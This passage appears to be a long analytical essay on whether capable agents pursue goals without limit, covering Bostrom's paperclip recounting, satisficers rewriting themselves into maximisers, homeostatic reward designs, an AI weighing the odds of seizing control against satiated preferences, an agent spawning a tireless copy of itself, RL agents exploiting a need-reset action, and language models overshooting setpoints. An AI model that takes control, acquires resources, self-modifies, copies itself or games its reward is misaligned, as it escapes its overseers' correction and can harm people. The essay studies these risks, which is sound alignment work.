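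One reply was that people do have a fixed underlying goal, which is to keep their bodies in working order. It is certainly harder to argue someone out of hunger or cold than out of most ideals. But people sometimes put an ideal first, as martyrs and hunger strikers do, so bodily needs seem to be strong motives that don't always override the others.

Another reply was that an agent with many aims needs a way to select which one to pursue at any moment. That is true, but the selection method needn't be a goal. The rat in Hull's theory makes whichever response is strongest, a rule that resolves every conflict without a further goal.

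The better argument for fixed goals comes from the second column of the lord's table. An agent that cares now about how the world will be later has a reason to stop its future self from wanting something else. A reply to nostalgebraist's later post adds that people will probably build such agents, because people care about future results and will want machines that bring them about. This is good reason to worry about planners with fixed goals, but it doesn't show that every capable agent must become one, and it doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't now care about the future.

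A weaker requirement than fixed goals is that an agent should already want whatever it can predict it will want later. Share prices work roughly like this. They move every day, but if everyone knew that a price would rise tomorrow, buyers would push it up today. An agent that met this requirement could still change its mind in ways it hadn't foreseen, such as after reading a novel or meeting someone. The tenant could no longer lose money on its Friday ticket, because at noon it would already want what it expected to want at night.

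Hobbes's lord doesn't meet the requirement. When he owns ten square miles and wants twelve, he has no use for the valley beyond those twelve, so he will accept almost nothing for his right to buy it. Two years later he will pay dearly to get that right back. If he took his predictable wants into account, he would keep the right to buy that valley and every valley after it. He would then behave very much like a land maximiser, even though he isn't one, and he would do so for the reason Hobbes gave, to secure what he will want later.

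## The agent told to make exactly a million paperclips

Hobbes's lord keeps conquering because his target keeps rising, but in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest, fixed target might not stop. He describes an AI that runs a factory, wants as many paperclips as possible, and turns the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Asking for exactly a million might not solve the problem, he argues, because a reasonable AI never assigns zero probability to having failed. It therefore expects to do slightly better by continuing, for example by recounting the paperclips, than by stopping.

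Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has made them and is 99.9 per cent sure of the number. A recount would catch nine out of ten possible mistakes and let the agent correct them, which raises its chance of success to 99.99 per cent and its expected utility by 0.0009. An equally good second recount adds 0.00009, and a third 0.000009. All the recounts together can't add more than 0.001, but each one still gives the agent a higher expected utility than stopping.

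The recount has value only because the agent can add or remove paperclips afterwards. If it couldn't, it would expect its confidence to average 99.9 per cent after counting, the same as before.

Bostrom's agent has a goal that can be fully met, but it can't be certain that it has met it. The toilet cistern doesn't have this problem because it has no mechanism for assessing whether its float is accurate.

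A small penalty for acting is enough to stop the recounting. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0001, the agent makes the first and skips the second. Even if the penalty were a thousand times smaller, the agent would make only three more. But this works only if the agent's own utility includes the penalty. If the agent cares only about paperclips, it loses nothing by taking the neighbours' land for a counting laboratory, however much they mind. Bostrom accepts that an agent might stop if its goal also penalised plans with very wide effects.

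*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's argument, points out that short time horizons also make building infrastructure less worthwhile. An agent that must have a million paperclips by midnight has no use for a laboratory that takes a year to build. But the agent can be unsure of the time as well as the count. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that midnight has not come yet, a recount is still worth 0.000009. "As soon as possible" is a worse instruction, because it sets no time after which checking is useless.

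A commenter on the guide suggests telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without otherwise disturbing the world. If the AI can't understand that, the commenter argues, it can't understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the AI would misunderstand us, but Bostrom's worry is that it would understand and still pursue the goal its designers had actually given it. The instruction helps only if the designers can make all of it part of the AI's goal.

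### Guarding the pile

The agent has a stronger reason to keep working if the number of paperclips has to stay at a million. Suppose it must stay there for a century, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that theft, fire or rust will change it. The chance that it stays at a million throughout is then 37 per cent. Walls that cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent raise this to 90 per cent, a gain of 0.54, or about six hundred times the gain from the first recount.

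The autopilot from the linear-quadratic example would have a similar reason if it could do more than turn the boat. A breakwater that halved the gusts' variance, s², would reduce its expected loss by about 0.81s² for each remaining step of a long voyage.

Materials, energy and computing power help an agent counter almost any disturbance, so even an agent with a modest, fixed setpoint may want a great deal of them. Hobbes similarly argued that a man who would be content with moderate power may seek more because he cannot otherwise secure what he has.

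### Content with good enough

Another approach is to build an agent that accepts any option above a threshold, like Simon's house seller. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is nine, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten.

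But a satisficer that can rewrite itself could become a maximiser. Because a maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, putting one in charge generally gives at least as high an expected utility as remaining a satisficer. The agent could therefore reach any threshold by becoming a maximiser that it could reach by its own plan. Armstrong argues that rewriting is the easier way if the plan is complicated and rewriting is simple.

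This shows that a satisficer has no preference against becoming a maximiser, which is weaker than showing that it prefers to become one. If it can easily make ten paperclips, it has no reason to prefer the rewrite. One of Armstrong's commenters gave a case in which it does. A satisficer with a threshold of nine goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, but it can take ten instead.

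The satisficer predicts that it would accept the nine, so it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so it would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficer therefore has to rewrite itself as a maximiser to reach its threshold. It could avoid this if it could commit beforehand to refusing the nine, but then it would behave like a maximiser anyway.

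Another commenter objected that satisfaction belongs inside the utility function, which should rise up to nine paperclips and then stay flat. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility. The two designs treat gambles differently. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips gives an average of ten, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer. The agent with the flat utility values that chance at 0.000009 paperclips and would rather make nine. It avoids such gambles, but it has the same reason as Bostrom's agent to keep counting its paperclips.

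### Several needs at once

Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, blame much of the trouble on agents that pursue a single goal without limit. Living things have many needs, and too much of anything harms them as well as too little. Pihlakas and Three Laws propose giving an AI several needs, with a reward equal to minus the weighted sum of their squared deviations from their setpoints. If every weight is 1, cutting one need's deviation from 10 to 9 raises the reward by 19, while cutting another's from 1 to 0 raises it by only 1. The agent therefore turns to whichever need is furthest from its setpoint, and they expect it to rest when all its needs are close to their setpoints.

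Suppose a paperclip agent also has a setpoint of 100 units of energy a day. It estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that its count is out by ten, so the expected penalty is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1, and a recount can reduce the penalty by at most that much. If a recount would take the agent one unit over its energy setpoint, it would add a penalty of 1, so the agent doesn't recount.

The second need stops the agent because recounting uses energy. A need that recounting doesn't affect, such as keeping the factory floor clean, would not stop it. Each need also gives the agent something else to protect. A 1 per cent daily chance of a power cut that leaves it 100 units short adds 100 to its expected penalty, so it may have reason to acquire a spare power station.

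Squared penalties also have no upper limit. The penalty for losing the whole pile would be 10¹², so even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it adds 1,000 to the expected penalty. For Bostrom's agent, whose utility is always 0 or 1, the same chance lowers expected utility by a billionth of the maximum. The squared penalty can therefore give an agent more reason to build walls to protect the pile.

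Pihlakas and Three Laws answer some of this. They would also give the agent needs for leaving its surroundings alone, and they warn that these must be bounded too, or the agent might use up the universe checking that it was safe. They also point out that whoever ordered the paperclips will collect them, so the agent needn't keep the number at its target forever. That is a good answer for a task that ends with a delivery, but not for a lasting setpoint such as a building's temperature.

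A commenter on their essay imagined an agent that finds all thought and action slightly unpleasant. It could rent a server and run a copy of itself with the laziness removed. In the earlier example, a recount gained 0.0009 and lost 0.0001 to effort, for a net gain of 0.0008. If writing the copy also takes 0.0001 of effort and the copy recounts tirelessly, the original agent's net gain is almost 0.0009, so it should write the copy. Pihlakas and Three Laws reply that the agent remains responsible for whatever its copy does. This gives the agent a reason to hold back only if what the copy does affects the agent's own needs, or if the agent expects someone to hold it to account.

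The designer also has to think of every need that matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies very capable agents that maximise a fixed objective defined over outcomes. It gives conditions under which this leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The model allows bounded objectives, so bounding each need on a list does not by itself exempt the list from this result. In the cases the paper considers, an agent that pursues an arbitrary objective very competently leaves people with almost nothing they value, whereas an untrained robot just falls over. The paper concludes that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can make it both safe and useful.

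### An AI that already has what it wants

Alex Mallen makes a more limited proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). Training may give an AI wants that its developers didn't intend, such as a desire for high scores from whatever grades its work. Some of these wants take few resources to satisfy, and Mallen thinks developers should consider satisfying nearly all of those, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. Similarly, most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly.

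Suppose the AI values complete satisfaction at 1 and getting caught at 0, and its developers offer it something it values at 0.99. If it trusts them completely, it has a reason to seize control only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99 per cent. With an offer worth only 0.3, that threshold would be 30 per cent. Distrust also lowers the threshold. If the AI thinks the developers are only 90 per cent likely to keep their promise of 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 per cent.

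This AI could still gain 0.01 by seizing control, more than ten times the 0.0009 for which Bostrom's agent keeps counting. It doesn't try because it would risk 0.99, whereas recounting risks nothing.

The protection therefore disappears if the AI is powerful enough to be sure of winning, and Mallen doesn't expect satisfaction to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. A weaker AI might overestimate its chances, or disbelieve the promise because developers have so much control over what it believes.

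Some AIs may also have wants that nobody can easily satisfy. If an AI's motivation is nine parts desire for high scores and one part desire for power, it will still act on its desire for power after it is given the scores. But it could lose the scores, so it would be more cautious than an AI that wanted only power. A satisfied AI might also work less hard, though Mallen thinks developers can test for this and perhaps train it away.

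The biggest practical difficulty is finding out what an AI wants. Mallen gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It may have none, or may have inferred that its developers would disapprove of them.

### Hitting a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues want to avoid maximising altogether. Agents in their SatisfIA project try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. A satisficer, by contrast, only has to reach its threshold and may exceed it by any amount.

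One of their examples is an agent that goes out to buy apples. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so two times out of three. Apples come in packs of three, and it can buy one pack or two. Suppose its target is three apples. If it walks and buys one pack, it gets exactly three. If it takes public transport and tosses a coin to choose between one pack and two, it averages 4.5 apples when it arrives in time and three overall, so both plans meet the target on average.

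If the agent's model of the world is correct, it can hit, on average, any target between the lowest and highest totals it could expect. The simplest method is to choose at random, with the right odds, between minimising the total and maximising it. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent restoring the Earth's pre-industrial temperature in this way might pick at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their own algorithm looks for less extreme actions at each step and adjusts the target for the remaining steps after each observation. Usually many plans hit a target but very few maximise a quantity, so an agent with a target can choose a safer plan.

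We can now compare what different paperclip agents do when they are 99.9 per cent sure of their count and a recount would raise this to 99.99 per cent.

| Agent | Stop | Recount | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility, free recounts | 0.999 | 0.9999 | Recounts |
| Bounded utility, each recount costs 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.9989 | Stops |
| Bounded utility, free recounts, 99% sure the deadline has passed | 0.999 | 0.999009 | Recounts |
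| Satisficer with a threshold of 99.9% | Acceptable | Acceptable | Either |
| Target of exactly 99.9% | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Stops |

The agents with bounded utility choose the option with the higher expected utility. A penalty for recounting or a deadline changes the expected utilities, but if the penalty is small enough, the agents may still recount. The agent with a target has a reason not to recount or turn itself into a maximiser, because either would take it past its target of 99.9 per cent.

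Only the satisficer and the agent with a target differ in kind from an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose the apple agent can choose no apples, six apples, or a fair coin toss between the two. Only the coin toss has an expected total of three, so the agent accepts it and rejects the other two options. As with the active inference agent's coin, no fixed utilities for numbers of apples can produce this choice. Even a utility that peaks at three apples, −(x − 3)², gives all three options an expected utility of −9.

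Armstrong's satisficer also violates the independence axiom. With a threshold of nine, it treats zero paperclips and eight paperclips as equally unacceptable. But if we replace each option with a gamble that gives a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of ten paperclips, the expected numbers are five and nine, and it accepts only the second gamble.

An agent that doesn't maximise can still be dangerous. A satisficer is free to recount forever or to build a maximiser. If an agent's target is the highest total it could expect, it can hit that target only by maximising. An agent with a moderate target still has to choose among the plans that hit it. Heitzig and colleagues consider preferring plans that keep the total from varying much, which sensibly favours walking to the market over taking public transport and tossing a coin. But if an agent with a target of a million paperclips on average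 minimised the variation, it would again have a reason to recount the pile and build walls around it.

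## A learner that can reset its own needs, and language models told to hold a level

The arguments about paperclips and apples assume an agent that follows its objective perfectly. An agent that has to learn may never find the best policy, and a language model that reads its objective in a prompt may not follow it. Experimenters have seen both failures in agents with bounded needs, the kind of design that Pihlakas and Three Laws predicted would discourage extremes.

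### Three needs and a reset

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in small simulated rooms divided into squares. In the DoorKey task, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent receives a reward of up to 1 for finishing, with less for a slower finish, and no reward for failing.

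Metoyer added a homeostatic reward to help the agents. Each agent has a need to explore, a need to grasp and a need to open. All three start at 0.5, grow a little at every step and can't go above 1. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking up the key removes the need to grasp, and opening the door removes the need to open. The setpoints are zero and the drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward at each step is the fall in drive. An agent that picks up the key when its need to grasp is 0.5 therefore gets a reward of 0.25 long before it reaches the goal.

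Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero, while for the others the same action did nothing. All of them learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. PPO usually rescales the gaps between actual and expected results so that they have the same spread in every batch of experience. Metoyer ran DoorKey with and without this rescaling. A run counted as solved if, in the last tenth of training, the agent finished at least 90 per cent of its episodes.

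| Growth of each need per step | Rescaling | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| **Total** | | **71 of 80** | **2 of 80** |

In KeyCorridor, the agents solved 20 of 20 runs without the reset and none of 20 with it.

### A reward that can't exceed 0.75

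It would be natural to conclude that the agents had found something more rewarding than the task, but Metoyer proves that they hadn't. The rewards over an episode largely cancel, as they did for the homeostatic learner. Without discounting, they add up to

total need relief = 0.75 − final drive

The drive is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75. The same limit holds with any discount factor. The reset doesn't affect the proof, because it sets the drive to zero, a value the drive can already take. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75 per episode, however often it resets its needs.

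Suppose instead that an agent in DoorKey resets its needs once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, the median length of the shortest route. At the slower growth rate, each need rises to at most 17/160, or about 0.11, so the final drive is at most 0.03 and the agent keeps at least 0.72 from need relief. Finishing at step 18 adds 0.97, for a total of about 1.69, more than twice what the agent could get by giving up.

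Fast-growing needs can greatly reduce an agent's return before it reaches the goal, so the cap alone doesn't prove that solving the task is always better. Metoyer therefore found the shortest solution to each of 200 room layouts per task and calculated its return. At the growth rates where agents had the reset, a plan that used it once or twice and then finished the task had a return of at least 1.46 on every layout, even with discounting. The margin was smaller in DoorKey when needs grew by 1/20 per step, a rate Metoyer tried only without the reset. There the shortest route had a return of 0.75 or less on 35 layouts. Dropping and picking up the key one extra time along the way raised the lowest return to 0.97.

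Metoyer made these checks after the experiments, and they assume an agent that can see the whole room, while the real agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. The checks are still strong evidence that the objective didn't cause the failure, because the best policy under that objective uses the reset and solves the task. The agents failed to learn that policy.

### What the agents learned instead

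Researchers call this sort of behaviour wireheading, after experiments such as Olds's, in which rats stimulated their own brains. The comparison is a little misleading, because Olds's rats pressed their pedal thousands of times an hour, while Metoyer's agents hardly settled on any behaviour and chose among their seven actions close to randomly. An agent choosing completely at random would reset its needs on 14 per cent of steps. In DoorKey, the trained agents did so on between 6 and 27 per cent, depending on the setting. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and usually wandered about until time ran out.

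The trained agents' needs were still well met. When Metoyer replayed the agents, their average drive was between 0.02 and 0.04, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum possible need relief.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. A random agent resets its needs about every seventh step, so it already gets nearly all the relief available. At the slower growth rate, a need rises from zero to only about 0.04 in seven steps. Picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.04², or less than 0.002, instead of 0.25, so the reward no longer guides the agent towards the key and the door.

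This loss of guidance can't be the full explanation, because agents with no need-based reward did better than agents that could produce that reward for themselves. With rescaling on, the agents without it solved 11 of 20 DoorKey runs and all 20 KeyCorridor runs. Metoyer also suggests that the frequent small rewards from resetting set the scale for each batch, and the rare reward for finishing gets lost among them. Switching off the rescaling would be the obvious test, but agents rewarded only for the task then solved no DoorKey runs, so resetting could not have made the result any worse.

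The training records show that the agents hadn't learned the task and then abandoned it. 79 of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of two million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had begun to learn how to get there. The others seem to have reached it by chance and learned little from it.

### A price for the reset

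Metoyer then charged agents for each reset, in DoorKey with the slower growth rate and rescaling on.

| Cost per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A random agent makes about 91 resets in a full episode. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, it would lose about 9 to gain at most 0.75, so it has a strong incentive to reset less. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops resetting when the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 lie on either side of that threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learner needs a higher penalty than a perfect planner to stop resetting.

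Metoyer predicted that a cost of 0.1 would fail, with only three runs solved. The experiments did not support nine of the 23 hypotheses, including this one. Metoyer lists every failure and wrote down the predictions before each round, though readers have to take the dates on trust.

Metoyer also expected growing needs to create urgency and so speed up learning. But agents whose needs grew first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew, a difference small enough to be chance. A control that rewarded the agent once for each useful event also solved all 20 runs. The homeostatic reward had helped because it rewarded finding the key and opening the door, which a designer could have done without giving the agent needs.

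With rescaling on and no reset, some DoorKey agents with growing needs learned to pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. No agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. The 9 agents at 1/40 account for the table's unsolved runs without the reset.

This didn't work well either. When needs grew by 1/20 per step, such agents kept the need to grasp low while the other two stayed close to their maximum, and their need relief totalled between −1.5 and −1.3 per episode. An agent that did nothing would end with all three needs at 1, for a total of 0.75 − 3 = −2.25. The habit was better than doing nothing but much worse than finishing the task. It also failed to spread to KeyCorridor as Metoyer had predicted. Agents there repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all later stopped.

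The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning method, PPO, with a single setting for how strongly it encourages random exploration. That setting could matter a lot, because the failed agents behave almost randomly. Even so, the results show that describing a deviation-minimising agent is different from building one. An observer who recorded only the three needs would describe an excellent regulator. Someone could distort the reading of Powers's thermostat by holding a match under its sensor, and the reset lets an agent distort its own readings in a similar way. A designer has to make sure that the easy way to lower the sensed deviation is also the useful way. A proof about the best policy doesn't guarantee that a learner will find that policy.

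### Two levels and a hundred steps

Language models seem to offer a short cut, since a designer can tell them the setpoint in words. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this on two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, each model completed ten 100-step trials of each task. At every step, it received the current figures and its rewards, and replied with the amounts to consume.

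In the simplest task, each model had to keep one bodily level near a target. The level randomly rose or fell by a few units at a time. The model could raise it by eating but had to wait for it to fall. Both models mostly managed this.

Another task had two such levels, A and B, each with a target of 100. Neither affected the other, so the model only had to do the same job twice. Here both models went wrong, often after a good start. This is how one of GPT-4o mini's trials went:

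| Step | Eaten for A | Eaten for B | A, relative to target | B, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

At the last step, A was six units short and the model ate exactly six units for it, while B was almost 11,000 units too high. In another trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began eating for B at every step and finished with B 227 units too high. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a milder problem in one trial. For long stretches it ate either nothing or exactly seven units, and B drifted up to 15 units above its target.

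Two further tasks had no setpoint. In one, the model divided up to ten units per step between two goals, and each goal yielded less the more it had already received, so an even split was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, moved to 7 and 3, then 8 and 2, then 9 and 1, and gave everything to the same goal from the eleventh step on. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance, but some trials still failed.

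In the other task, the model harvested potatoes that grew back faster if it left more of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many. GPT-4o mini let the stock recover fully, then harvested two, three and four potatoes in rotation, although it could have taken more.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how many trials failed. They wanted to illustrate types of failure, not rank models, and they published the logs so that others could count the failures. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that some trials succeeded to the end, but that models which went wrong usually didn't recover. They distrust averages because failures start at different steps and may involve either quantity, so averaging could make two lopsided trials look balanced. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but a count of failed trials would have avoided the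 problem. Without that count, we know that these failures happen and what they look like, but not how often to expect them.

### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser, because the model drifts from balancing several goals to maximising one quantity without limit. They list several possible causes, including that models fall back on maximisation when uncertain and that they increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions.

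The model's behaviour looks much more like continuing a number series than maximising, although B's final level does look like the work of a maximiser. For long stretches it requested 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on, adding five each time. The supply was unlimited, so it could have requested a million units at any step if it were maximising B. The split between 7 and 3 also changed like a series, shifting by one unit at a time until it reached 10 and 0. Nor was the model maximising its reward, which got worse as B moved further from its target.

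The best evidence for repetition comes from the trial that ended 227 units over. Near the end, when B was more than 200 units too high, GPT-4o mini ate 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units for it on successive steps. A maximiser wouldn't have cut down, and a model correcting its mistake would have stopped eating for B at once. The rotation of two, three and four potatoes also fits repetition, since it left food unharvested.

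Repetition doesn't explain why both models could hold a single level, since they had a long record of their own actions to copy in that task too. In its abstract, a later version of *BioBlue* favours repetition as the mechanism but calls this an open question, and it still describes the behaviour as biased towards unbounded maximisation.

The trial in the table suggests a possible answer. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, GPT-4o mini usually ate for A when A was short and for B when it wasn't, whether or not B needed anything. With only one level, the model has nothing else to feed, so it has to wait. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider that the models may have trouble doing nothing when they have two levels to maintain. If so, the mistake begins when the model fails to wait and grows as the model repeats it.

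Their other suggestions fit less well. One is that developers may train models on a plain weighted sum of several rewards, under which pursuing one goal and neglecting the rest can be good enough. That might explain the lopsided splits, but eating for B when B is far above its target lowers B's reward and does nothing for A, so no positive weights would favour doing so. They also suggest that long, repetitive tasks may push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, as boredom or fatigue might in a person, but holding one level for 100 steps is just as repetitive.

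An experimenter could test the main explanations fairly simply by hiding the record of earlier steps and showing the models only the present levels and the instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models didn't strictly need that record. If the models were copying their own actions, the long runaway series should disappear, whereas a model that falls back on maximising would probably still overeat.

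### Newer models and inherited habits

In a related experiment, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in simulations where the goal changes after 16 steps, and measured how far they drifted from the goal they were supposed to follow. Most showed almost no drift when they produced the whole history themselves. When the experimenters supplied a history that included the change of goal, most of the models drifted afterwards. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its "thinking" mode, resisted completely.

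These simulations don't involve setpoints, and each result comes from only five runs. But they show that a record of past actions can pull a model away from its goal, as the repetition account requires. They also suggest that newer models are less likely to start drifting by themselves, so the failures of two small models from 2024 may be a poor guide to what current models would do when told to hold two levels.

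The two-level task needs very little intelligence. The random changes in the published logs are never larger than seven units, so a program that ate only enough to make up any shortfall in each level would keep both close to their targets. GPT-4o mini roughly followed this rule for the first few dozen steps of some trials. Based on those steps alone, it could fairly be described as a deviation-minimising agent, and a utility function that peaks at both targets would also fit its choices. In later steps, only a utility function that kept rising with B would come close to fitting them, and no fixed function of the two levels fits the whole trial.

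A cistern's float and valve respond to the present water level, regardless of earlier flushes. Stating a setpoint in a language model's prompt doesn't create such a mechanism, because the model's next action also depends on everything else in its context. A designer who needs a level held could have ordinary code hold it and use the language model only to choose the target.
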